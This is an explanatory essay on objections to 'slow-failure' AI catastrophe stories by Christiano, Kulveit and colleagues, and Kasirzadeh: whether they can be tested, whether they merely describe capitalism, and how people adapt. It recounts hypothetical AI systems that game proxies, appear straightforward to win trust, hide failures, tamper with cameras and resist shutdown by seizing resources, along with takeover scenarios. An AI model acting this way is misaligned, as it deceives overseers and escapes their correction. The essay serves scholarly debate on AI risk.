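# Objections to slow-failure AI stories: that they cannot be tested, describe ordinary social problems, or underrate human adaptation

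## What the slow-failure stories claim

A slow-failure story describes how humans could lose control to artificial intelligence (AI) through many small steps, with no single takeover event at the start. Companies, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions to AI piece by piece, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back. In the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

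Most of the debate is about three texts. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) comes from academic philosophy. The idea had reached general news readers by the autumn of 2026, through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

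### Christiano's Part I: measurable goals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a post describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Part I of the post starts with an example about persuasion. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice deserves his vote, because there is no comparable result to measure. The helper has to understand what would make the advice good. Easily measured goals already have the advantage in most institutions, and Christiano expects machine learning to increase it, because it lets people search through a huge number of strategies for whatever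 scores best.

In slow-failure stories, people direct AI using proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. Reported crime can stand in for safety, for example, and profit for the value a company delivers to its customers. Christiano gives an example from law enforcement. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. At first, catching and deterring criminals may be a good way to do this. Eventually, he predicts, the AI improves these measures by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens, which gives residents a false sense of security.

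A milder version has already happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' pay and promotion. Officers responded by misreporting crimes. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. (Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they deserve some caution.)

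Christiano thinks people will fix the proxies for a while by noticing abuses, choosing better measures and adding restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people automate that too, and the automated correctors pursue some measurable goal of their own. A country that slows this process falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people do get richer. Thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the symptoms resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying or employees who serve themselves instead of their employer. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that the world has gone badly wrong. In the long run, human values become one fairly weak influence among many on what happens.

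### Christiano's Part II: influence-seeking

Part II adds a greater danger, influence-seeking, which is a tendency to gain and keep power or resources, whatever the task. Some early readers took "influence" to mean skill at persuasion, but Christiano replied that he had control of the military in mind as a central example.

His argument is about how developers train AI systems. Training searches over a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well on some objective. If the search finds a system that understands its situation and seeks influence, that system would also score well, because a good score is how a system gets deployed and trusted. Developers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether they have such a system or one that simply does the job.

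Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He sees reason to worry because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might settle into roughly the right behavior before it is clever enough to gain anything by gaming the test. On balance, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

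Influence-seeking behavior is hard to remove once it appears in AI systems. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Detecting systems that seek influence also requires knowing something they do not. When AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems must do the detecting, and they may seek influence too.

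For a long time, influence-seeking systems mostly provide useful services and give reasonable advice. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. The serious danger begins when society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point, good behavior no longer benefits the influence-seeking systems as it did before. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, which push other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, and those fail too. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one the influence-seeking systems are still around, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

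Christiano also allows for a quieter ending, in which military leaders one day issue an order and find that it has no effect.

The "slow" failure Christiano described could still happen fairly quickly. In the comments, he wrote that the period covered by Part I could look "pretty brief" to an onlooker, and he suggested that an outright machine takeover might follow within about a year. He focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the last time people could still do something.

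### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues leave out the coordinated power-seeking. In their version AI improves step by step, machines become more competitive than people at almost everything, and humans lose their influence as a result. The argument has six claims, in this order:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, mostly produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences. Nothing about these systems guarantees that they will go on doing so.
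2. Two things keep them that way. People act on them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labor and thought. The authors call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If the systems come to need less human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
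4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. A company can spend its profits on shaping regulation, for instance, and the new rules can bring it more profit.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, humans end up unable to command meaningful resources or influence outcomes. Even staying alive may become difficult. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

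They illustrate the third claim with the example of a state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. According to the fifth claim, people could not easily use politics to protect their economic position, because the firms that gain from replacing workers would have more and more money to influence policy and public opinion.

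Kulveit and colleagues claim that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system faithfully followed the instructions of the group operating it. This claim was described as slightly counterintuitive in Rob Wiblin's interview with the co-author David Duvenaud for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Christiano's post, by contrast, begins with a failure of intent alignment. A technical solution to that problem would undercut Part II of the post, but Kulveit and colleagues would still be worried. So would Clarke, who suspected that even Part I could happen despite such a solution. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Position* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

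Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment is a fall in humanity's share of influence, and it can happen while living standards rise. For example, a founder whose stake falls from 50 percent to 1 percent while her company grows a thousandfold becomes much richer but no longer controls the company. Absolute disempowerment is the loss of the resources and abilities that people need to look after themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think relative loss could turn into absolute loss, because human flourishing takes up a substantial share of the world's resources, which people without influence may be unable to keep.

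Kasirzadeh proposes a different route, the "accumulative hypothesis", in which many less severe harms from AI build up and interact, weakening society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents brings down markets and public order after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses.

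### Mechanism, end state and early signs

Each story makes separate claims about a mechanism (what causes people to lose influence), an end state (where the process stops), and early signs (what we should see along the way). Evidence for one claim may lend little support to the others. For example, CompStat is decent evidence that officials will game a proxy but poor evidence that societies get stuck with bad proxies, since, as Clarke notes, people eventually caught the misreporting.

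The end state depends on lock-in, the point after which a change can no longer be reversed without unacceptable losses. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses a stricter standard, calling a societal change "practically irreversible" only if no motivated group could undo it, given the will, knowledge and resources available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to disempowerment, which counts as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. On that definition, an AI system taking over a person's job becomes a reason for existential concern only when people lose the means to revise the arrangement.

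Clarke thought Christiano's post was thin on exactly this point, and offered five ways in which Part I could become permanent:

- Competition punishes anyone who gives up the AI systems first.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- The measured numbers look good, so there is genuine disagreement about whether a problem exists.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people stop learning the skills that they would need to replace them.
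- The systems themselves work against attempts to change them, because any change would lower their scores.

The closest historical parallel Clarke found is the colonization of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, since tribes without guns fared terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori better off at first. But the sales let in more settlers, and once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Clarke treats this as tentative evidence that such a loss can happen, but says it is far from decisive.

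Clarke lists four possibilities for how bad the locked-in world would be. At the worst end, humans slowly die out, much as insects do in our world. In the second, people live without disease but also without freedom or understanding, absorbed in addictive virtual realities. In the third, life is better than today, but human values are only one influence on the future. In the fourth, people correct the proxies along the way and lead worthwhile lives, and the main loss is that humanity never uses all the resources of space. Clarke reads Christiano as having the third in mind, which would be relative but not absolute disempowerment. Two people can therefore both accept "the slow-failure story" and disagree about whether it ends in comfort or extinction.

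The early signs are the least developed part of these stories. Part I suggests a growing gap between official measures and what they stand for, along with a vague public sense that something is wrong. Part II suggests occasional dramatic failures of automated systems, but Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings before the large one. Kulveit and colleagues would look for falling reliance on human work and judgment, and they call for research on estimating the degree of disempowerment. Kasirzadeh wants monitors in each sector to watch for harms that compound, but she admits that they still need significant development.

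Critics have raised three main objections. The first is that nobody can test these stories, because they are so vague that good news and bad news fit them equally well. The second is that they describe ordinary faults of capitalism and bureaucracy and relabel them as AI problems. The third is that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and collective action through which societies change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops this third objection at length.

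## The objection that the stories cannot be tested

People who call the slow-failure stories untestable usually have two complaints. One is that the stories are vague, because nobody has said precisely what should happen or when. The other is that they are self-sealing, because supporters can count every outcome as evidence for them. Adding detail can fix the first problem, but it won't fix the second if the details cover every possible outcome.

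### No dates, thresholds or variables

Six sentences in Part I of Christiano's post begin with "Eventually", and none gives a date. In one, corporations make their profits mostly through manipulation, capture of regulators, extortion and theft. Someone checking the story in 2030 would not know what to look up, because Christiano does not say how far reported crime must differ from actual crime, what share of decisions AI must make, or how many failed reforms would show that reform no longer works.

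Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, ran into this problem when he went back to the post for examples of influence-seeking systems to quote. He found it "all very vague". Christiano describes automated systems failing after a local shock and setting off failures in others, but Ngo could not tell what those systems would be doing or what would make a shock impossible to recover from. He asked whether AI would have to control the military or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He came away thinking the scenario was less likely. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that the post had few concrete details, but he still found it more convincing than most descriptions of the future, which tend to assume that everyone ignores the problem.

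The most important omission is a threshold for how much of the economy AI must run before the story applies. Clarke reads Part I as describing a world in which AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, imagined a figure above 90%. A high threshold is sensible, since people who still do most of the work can presumably still correct the machines. But it also postpones any test until the world has changed drastically, so decades of good results with AI running 5% or 50% of the economy would not count as evidence against the story.

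The same commenter nevertheless counted present-day worries about biased algorithms as evidence for the story, arguing that nobody can measure fairness. That seems inconsistent, because if bad news from before AI reaches the threshold counts for the story, good news from that period must count against it.

### What readers thought Christiano meant

Readers of a story clear enough to test should at least agree about what happens in it, but Christiano's readers did not. The news site Vox wrote that his first scenario "doesn't precisely envision human extinction" and was instead about human irrelevance. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, blamed Christiano's phrasing, saying that the post systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. On Shulman's reading, every army worth anything is robotic by that stage, and AI systems end up controlling or building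 a force that even a united humanity could not beat.

Christiano accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that robot armies are an important part of Part II and that he had miscommunicated the end state. But he did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I. He expects that developers will probably be able to build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to choose actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. In his account, the videos will still look fine after things have gone wrong, and seeing the problem will require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow.

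Shulman replied that Christiano had written about how a system like this could tamper with the camera. Christiano thought most ways of tampering would leave hints a weaker AI could catch, at least for a long time. Shulman also doubted that a halfway world could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier damage, but if they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

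So Christiano and Shulman, who both worried about an AI takeover, drew different expectations from the same text. If AI became very powerful and for some time afterward nobody died and life looked fine on camera, Christiano's account implies that this might be how failure looks from the inside, while Shulman's implies that it would be a fairly good sign that people were still in charge.

Ngo misread the story in another way. His long critique of Part I took it to be about narrow AI, meaning systems without general reasoning ability that companies and governments adopt under competitive pressure. He argued that such systems could not do the damage Christiano describes. A police AI that keeps independent surveys from revealing the true level of crime, despite human opposition, has to understand many things that nobody measures. A system that understands that much can probably also learn a vaguely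 worded goal, as people do.

Christiano answered that he had not meant to limit the story to narrow AI. He was also agnostic about whether the systems would pursue the measured goals or unrelated values picked up in training. Ngo asked why Part I was then titled "You get what you measure". Christiano said that Part I is the case where people get what they measure and Part II is the case where they don't, and that he expected the real world to be a mixture. Ngo added a note to his critique saying that he no longer fully endorsed it, because he seemed to have attacked something Christiano did not mean.

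Readers also disagree about the ending. The commenter who suggested the 90% figure imagines that everyone alive in Part I leads a great life but has little control over the long-term future. The commenter described this picture to about six other people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. Donald Hobson, replying to Clarke's article, expected the same story to end with AI systems filling the universe with something like molecular smiley faces.

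Some of this breadth was deliberate. Christiano left out the final takeover partly because he wanted a description that would be reasonably accurate whatever he believed about the speed of later AI progress. Breadth makes a story more likely to come true, but it also means that fewer events could contradict it.

### Why "easy to measure"?

Even with dates and thresholds, Christiano's story might be about the wrong variable. A critic on the Alignment Forum pointed out that AI is likely to improve unevenly in many respects. Economists can easily measure a country's GDP, for example, but they get at most a few hundred data points, far too few for deep learning. AI might therefore improve quickly in microeconomics and lag behind in macroeconomics. Somebody could write an alarming story about that, or about AI that is very capable in general but bad at reasoning about causes. Why should the gap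 between measurable and unmeasurable goals be the one that leads to catastrophe?

The critic also doubted that "easy to measure" was a natural category, because a broad interpretation still leaves out a lot that seems important, and a narrow one doesn't identify any single way for things to go wrong.

The usual answer is that AI will eventually overcome its other weaknesses, but that learning to do what people mean instead of what they measure is the step most likely to fail. Christiano gave a reason for this when Tobias Baumann, another reader, asked something similar. He said that machine learning is to a large extent trying many things and doing more of what works, which requires developers to have some way to tell what worked. He agreed that this is not a necessary feature of AI. It's a decent answer, partly because it means evidence could count against the story. If AI systems became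 as good at vague goals as at scored ones while developers still had no solution to alignment, Part I would lose its main premise.

### When every outcome fits

The complaint that Christiano's story is self-sealing starts with its early signs. Good economic figures fit the story because appearing prosperous is one of the AI systems' goals, and bad figures would hardly count against it. Protest fits because Christiano expects poorly aimed populist movements, but a lack of protest also fits because law enforcement may be suppressing complaints.

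Disagreement about whether the story is true is also consistent with it. Christiano expects such disagreement, and Clarke lists it among the routes to lock-in, so the story already accounts for skeptics who argue that nothing is wrong.

In a comment on Christiano's post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events, and said the problems in Part I were already quite bad before machine learning. Other readers think the story cannot apply until AI runs most of the economy. Nothing in the post shows which of them is right.

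Clarke offers predictive policing as an early example of the kind of failure Christiano had in mind. He says that the algorithms US police departments use are biased against people of color, and that departments keep them because they help meet crime targets on a limited budget. Shah was not sure that this was an example, because someone who had full control and cared about the long term might still prefer less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm to more crime, higher costs and biased humans. Clarke called this a good point. They disagreed only about whether the case counted as Christiano's kind of failure, not about what the algorithms did.

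In Christiano's defense, these predictions follow from the mechanism he describes. If AI systems work to improve the visible signs of success, those signs should improve. He did not invent the predictions afterward to explain away bad results. An auditor who suspects a skilled embezzler also expects the books to balance. Her suspicion may be reasonable, but the balanced books are not evidence for it, so she has to count the cash to test it.

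### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He complained that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life to save the child, Adler's theory explains both acts by feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by a particular amount, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount.

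The prediction that "humans will eventually lose control" fails Popper's test of falsifiability. No number of good years can contradict a prediction without a deadline, because the loss could still come later. Observations could count against other parts of the stories, such as Christiano's claim that machine learning widens the gap between pursuing measurable goals and pursuing unmeasurable ones, and Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions will tend to serve people less well once they no longer depend on people's work. Popper's criterion is therefore a strong objection to the stories' timing and endings, but a much weaker one to their mechanisms.

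Strict falsifiability is also too high a standard for claims about probability. A healthy ninety-year-old smoker does not refute the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. The slow-failure stories are claims about what is likely too, so it would be unfair to reject them just because no single observation could refute them.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, noticed that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one bad result, and that they are often right not to. They keep its central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, by what these adjustments achieve. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already happened. One of his examples of a degenerating programme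 was Marxism. Its followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society, and when it took place in Russia instead, they explained why the prediction had failed.

To apply this to slow failure, we need to look at how the stories have changed. In 2020 Clarke added five routes to lock-in. According to a later comment under the original post, Christiano has said he considers the catastrophic versions of Part I a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem would become permanent. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a version in which AI systems can do exactly what their operators ask.

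In that last change, Kulveit and colleagues proposed a different cause of doom, one that did not require disobedience. A suspicious reader could point out that they did so soon after chatbots turned out to be fairly obedient, but their theory could be wrong for reasons of its own. It would count against the theory if governments and companies kept serving people whose work they no longer needed. Clarke was filling in missing details, not rescuing a failed prediction. It seems premature to call the programme degenerating, but calling it progressive would require a surprising fact that researchers expected because of these stories and then found.

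### How much an observation should change a belief

Bayes's rule gives a more precise version of the complaint. It says how much a person should believe a claim after seeing some evidence:

P(story | evidence) = P(story) × P(evidence | story) ÷ P(evidence)

P(story) is the prior, or how likely the person thought the story was before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | story) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the story is true. P(evidence) is the overall chance of seeing it, whether or not the story is true.

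Suppose someone gives the slow-failure story a 20% chance of being true, then reads that official figures look good while many people feel that something is wrong. She might put the probability of reading this at 0.9 if the story is true and 0.85 if it is false, because such reports appear all the time in large economies. Her belief in the story then rises to about 21%: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 0.18 / 0.86 ≈ 0.21.

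Now suppose she sees something that has a probability of 0.6 if the story is true and only 0.1 if it is false. This is a discriminating observation, meaning one that is much more likely on one account than on its rival. The table compares the two cases using made-up numbers.

| Kind of evidence | Chance if the story is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if she sees it | Belief if she does not |
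|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble that looks ordinary | 0.90 | 0.85 | 21% | 14% |
| Discriminating observation | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 10% |

Weak evidence can add up, but slowly. Ten reports of the first kind would bring her to about 31%, and only if they were independent. Ten articles about misleading statistics may all describe the same few cases, so people who collect examples of bad metrics can easily become more certain than their collection justifies.

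The arithmetic also shows what is wrong with a self-sealing belief. If seeing some evidence would raise her confidence, not seeing it must lower her confidence. Her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, must average the 20% she started with. In the second row, she has a 20% chance of ending at 60% and an 80% chance of ending at 10%, which averages 20%. Someone who becomes more worried whether the economic figures are good or bad is therefore being inconsistent.

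Vagueness causes a different problem. If Christiano's post does not say how likely some event is, supporters can decide afterward that they expected it all along.

A lack of useful evidence doesn't make the story false, so a person who finds none should stay at 20%. The disagreement is then about the prior. Ngo argued in his critique that the story was a highly exceptional claim and needed equally exceptional evidence. He said that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people tend to stop the harmful uses. Someone who agrees with him might start at 1%, and even the discriminating observation would raise that person's estimate to only about 6%.

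### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a forceful recent version of the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They are replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rather than to slow-failure stories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that once such systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

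Barnett and colleagues would accept evidence short of a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting every new fact to suit their views. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

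Among the slow stories, the cookie argument has some force against Christiano's Part II, because we would see good early behavior whether or not the systems were seeking influence. It has much less force against Part I or gradual disempowerment, because neither needs a hidden motive. The police AI in Part I hides failures because its operators reward it for low complaint numbers, and an outsider can find out what the operators reward.

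The demand for predictions about earlier systems also needs adjusting, because Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues do say what should happen before the end. But most of these early signs belong in the first row of the table, since they would be nearly as common if the stories were false. This leaves a weaker objection, that the predictions can't yet do much to change anyone's mind.

The essay's positive argument is less useful against slow-failure stories. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between an AI that is powerless and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it off but it couldn't easily conquer the world either. They argue that while AI systems are in this range, people can observe problems and correct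 them. This may be a good reply to a story about sudden takeover, but the slow stories are about people losing the ability to make corrections during the gradual period, so the argument assumes what those stories dispute.

Barnett and colleagues do have evidence that correction works. They say OpenAI's language models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them. But Christiano also expects people to fix problems successfully for a while. Early successes are therefore likely on both accounts, so they are only weak evidence for one over the other.

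At the end of the essay, Barnett and colleagues concede that the most plausible risks from AI are those with direct precedents in existing systems. They name sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score works). Both look much like the mechanism in Part I. By the essay's own standard, then, Christiano's mechanism is a reasonable concern, even if the catastrophe he describes is not.

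That doesn't show that Christiano had foresight. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay pointed out that researchers knew about reward hacking long before anyone used it as an argument for doom. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a learning program for steering a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for steering away, and it learned to ride in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that was rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. The commenter was criticizing people who credit Yudkowsky with foresight, but the point applies to Christiano too, and Lakatos would not have counted reward hacking as a new fact because it was already known.

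### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a claim that is hard to check now may still be testable later. A commenter on the Forum copy of the essay said that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that a sound logical argument is a reason for concern in the meantime. This is right, but people who can predict the end of a process can usually predict something about the middle too. For example, an epidemiologist who expects millions of infections within five months will also have a rough figure for month two.

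There are exceptions. A beginner can safely predict that she will lose to a chess computer without predicting any of its moves. But her confidence rests on fixed rules and a huge number of earlier games, whereas nobody has seen a civilization hand control to AI.

The later test also has to come while people can still understand the result and act on it. This is a problem for Part I, because Christiano expects AI systems to undermine people's ability to see what is going wrong. Decisive evidence might come only after lock-in. Kulveit and colleagues' account has less of this problem, because society's dependence on human work should fall visibly well before humans lose control.

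I think the strongest reply is that researchers can test the mechanism separately from the ending. Part I depends on at least three claims: that AI gives measurable goals a growing advantage, that people eventually become unable to correct the proxies, and that the result is very hard to reverse. Researchers can study each claim on a smaller scale, in a company, a police department, or a computer simulation.

 

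It still has limits. If each of the three claims has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%. Small-scale evidence is weakest for the last claim, because people outside CompStat could catch the misreporting, but there is no one outside a whole society to do the same.

The remaining reply is that the optimistic view is just as vague. "People will adapt" has no dates or thresholds either. Barnett and colleagues do not say how many failed patches, or how long a delay, would show that correcting AI step by step had stopped working. Optimists can make their view impossible to refute in the same way, by treating every solved problem as proof that society adapts and every unsolved one as a problem society hasn't addressed yet. If both camps expect the same events over the next ten years, neither can refute the other in that time,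 and it's unfair to call only one unfalsifiable.

However, a single clear case of humans permanently losing control would refute the claim that they never will, while no period of continued human control can refute the claim that they eventually will lose it. Both sides would do better to attach numbers to their predictions. For example, an optimist might predict that governments will repair any serious harm from AI within five years of its discovery, and a pessimist might predict that each repair will take longer than the one before. Other people could then check both predictions.

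## The objection that the stories describe capitalism and bureaucracy

Christiano predicts that automated systems will pursue whatever is easy to measure, capture regulators and become too hard to correct. A critic can fairly ask what AI has to do with these problems, since similar ones arose without it. Companies put profit ahead of the public long before AI existed, police departments manipulated their own crime figures under CompStat, and industries have often steered the agencies that regulate them.

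Several writers have argued that the frightening machine already exists. They disagree about which machine it is and what to do about it.

### Companies as slow AIs

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang sees the machines in these stories as Silicon Valley companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries. To pick more, it might keep redesigning itself and eventually cover the Earth in strawberry fields, killing everyone as a side effect. Chiang thought the AI was doing what every tech startup wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors.

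He says the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. Corporations lack it too. The people running them can presumably think this way, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it and pushes them to treat whatever succeeds in the market as good.

Chiang worried less about superintelligence than about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which escaped antitrust action because they did not raise prices for consumers. He found it ironic that technologists wanted to align future AI with human goals when nobody had aligned Facebook with the public good. His argument supports regulation, but he ends by asking companies to rethink how they practice capitalism, a surprisingly mild remedy given his claim that capitalism erodes insight.

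Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, independently made a similar comparison. In *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a talk, he calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argues that every company, whatever it sells, needs revenue as an animal needs air, and that sometimes the easiest way to get revenue is to change the rules.

Stross describes two ways in which regulation fails. Regulators can be captured, because regulating a complicated industry takes people who understand it, and most of them come from the industry. His example is Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer who headed the US Federal Communications Commission when it voted to drop its net neutrality rules. Regulation can also lag behind the industry. Uber had been spreading around the world for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

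Stross gives examples of governments restraining an industry, including safety rules for cars and bans on leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting refrigerants, but he offers no solution for AI.

Dominic Leggett makes the most extreme claim, in the 2021 conference poster *Feeding the Beast*. He says global corporate capitalism already does what the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected of a superintelligence: it protects itself, keeps its goals fixed, improves its own thinking and acquires resources. He argues that because shareholders can lose only what they invested, most of them care only about returns. Anyone in a company who argues for other priorities, from the shop floor to the chief executive, risks losing their position. The companies that most ruthlessly ignore everything but returns attract the most capital. They can then buy regulation that lets them leave the cost of pollution and other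 harms out of their prices.

Leggett concludes that this system is almost certainly an existential threat. His poster proposes no policy, but if he is right, controlling AI but not corporate markets would leave most of the danger in place.

### Markets and bureaucracies as older monsters

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, focus on how large systems simplify information more than on greed. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), they argue that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. The title refers to an internet meme that shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H.P. Lovecraft's fiction, hiding behind a friendly mask.

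Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains what markets, bureaucracies and language models have in common. Prices let a company that makes car batteries buy lithium without knowing how it is mined. Officials can govern millions of strangers by sorting them into categories. A language model condenses more text than anyone could read. All of these systems throw away detail, and all can seem monstrous to someone who loses a job or lands in the wrong category. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong similarly describes language models as the latest wave of "slow-AI" systems.

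Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make the academic case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They say it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents, and that print, markets and bureaucracies are better comparisons. One of their examples closely resembles Christiano's account. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and the economy looked stable, but trouble was building in the housing market, which they paid little attention to.

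They expect AI to have a similar effect, drawing policymakers toward what it makes visible and away from the rest, and to give more power to those who can use it fully. They base their remedy on how societies tempered print with editors and libel laws, and markets with deposit insurance and securities regulators. These institutions appeared only because people worked hard for them, and they needed constant revision.

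### Three versions of the claim

These critics make three separate claims, sometimes in the same essay:

- **AI adds nothing new.** Markets and bureaucracies already escape human control, and AI poses no danger beyond theirs.
- **AI speeds up an existing fault.** Companies and governments already pursue bad proxies, and AI helps them do it faster or with less resistance.
- **Talk of AI draws attention from those responsible.** People who worry about what machines might do stop watching what executives and officials are doing.

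Only the claim that AI adds nothing new contradicts the slow-failure stories, and it is hard to find anyone who holds it consistently. Farrell comes close when he writes that machine learning will overturn us no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have. But he also points out a new difficulty, that tracing why a language model produced its answer is much harder than following the paper trail of a bureaucratic decision, which people can usually do, at least in principle.

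Saying that these problems are nothing new is also not very reassuring when the comparison is with the Industrial Revolution. Farrell and colleagues say that treating AI as a social technology should raise our estimate of its possible impact, because earlier social technologies helped transform whole societies.

Their argument about agents weakens some stories more than others. In early 2025 they judged that AI systems were very far from having human abilities such as revising beliefs and forming new goals, though they saw no reason in principle why a later system could not have them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If they are right, Christiano's Part II is less plausible, because it requires systems that seek influence. The argument matters less for gradual disempowerment,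 which requires only systems that can do people's jobs. A tax office that replaces its clerks with software stops depending on clerks, whether or not the software has goals of its own.

The claim that AI speeds up an existing fault fits the slow-failure stories well, because both Christiano and Kulveit et al. start from faults that institutions already have. Stross agrees with these stories more than his jokes about Musk suggest. He thinks the law works badly against companies and would work even worse against true AIs that change too fast for it. Leggett says that companies already use computers to predict and manipulate people, hold down wages and influence politics. By 2023 Chiang was asking how to stop AI from becoming another McKinsey, the consulting firm, according to an extract in Schneier (2023), *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*. He feared that companies would use it to cut costs as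 "capital's willing executioners".

Speeding up an old problem can also turn it into a different problem. Suppose a court takes eight years to decide how the law applies to a new kind of business. If such businesses change substantially every ten years, the ruling comes in time to matter. If AI makes them change every two years instead, the business will have already changed four times when the court rules.

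Something similar may be true of profit. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an earlier blog post, asks whether pursuing profit was for a long time close to, but never the same as, improving human lives. If so, companies could have pursued profit fairly safely while they were only moderately good at it.

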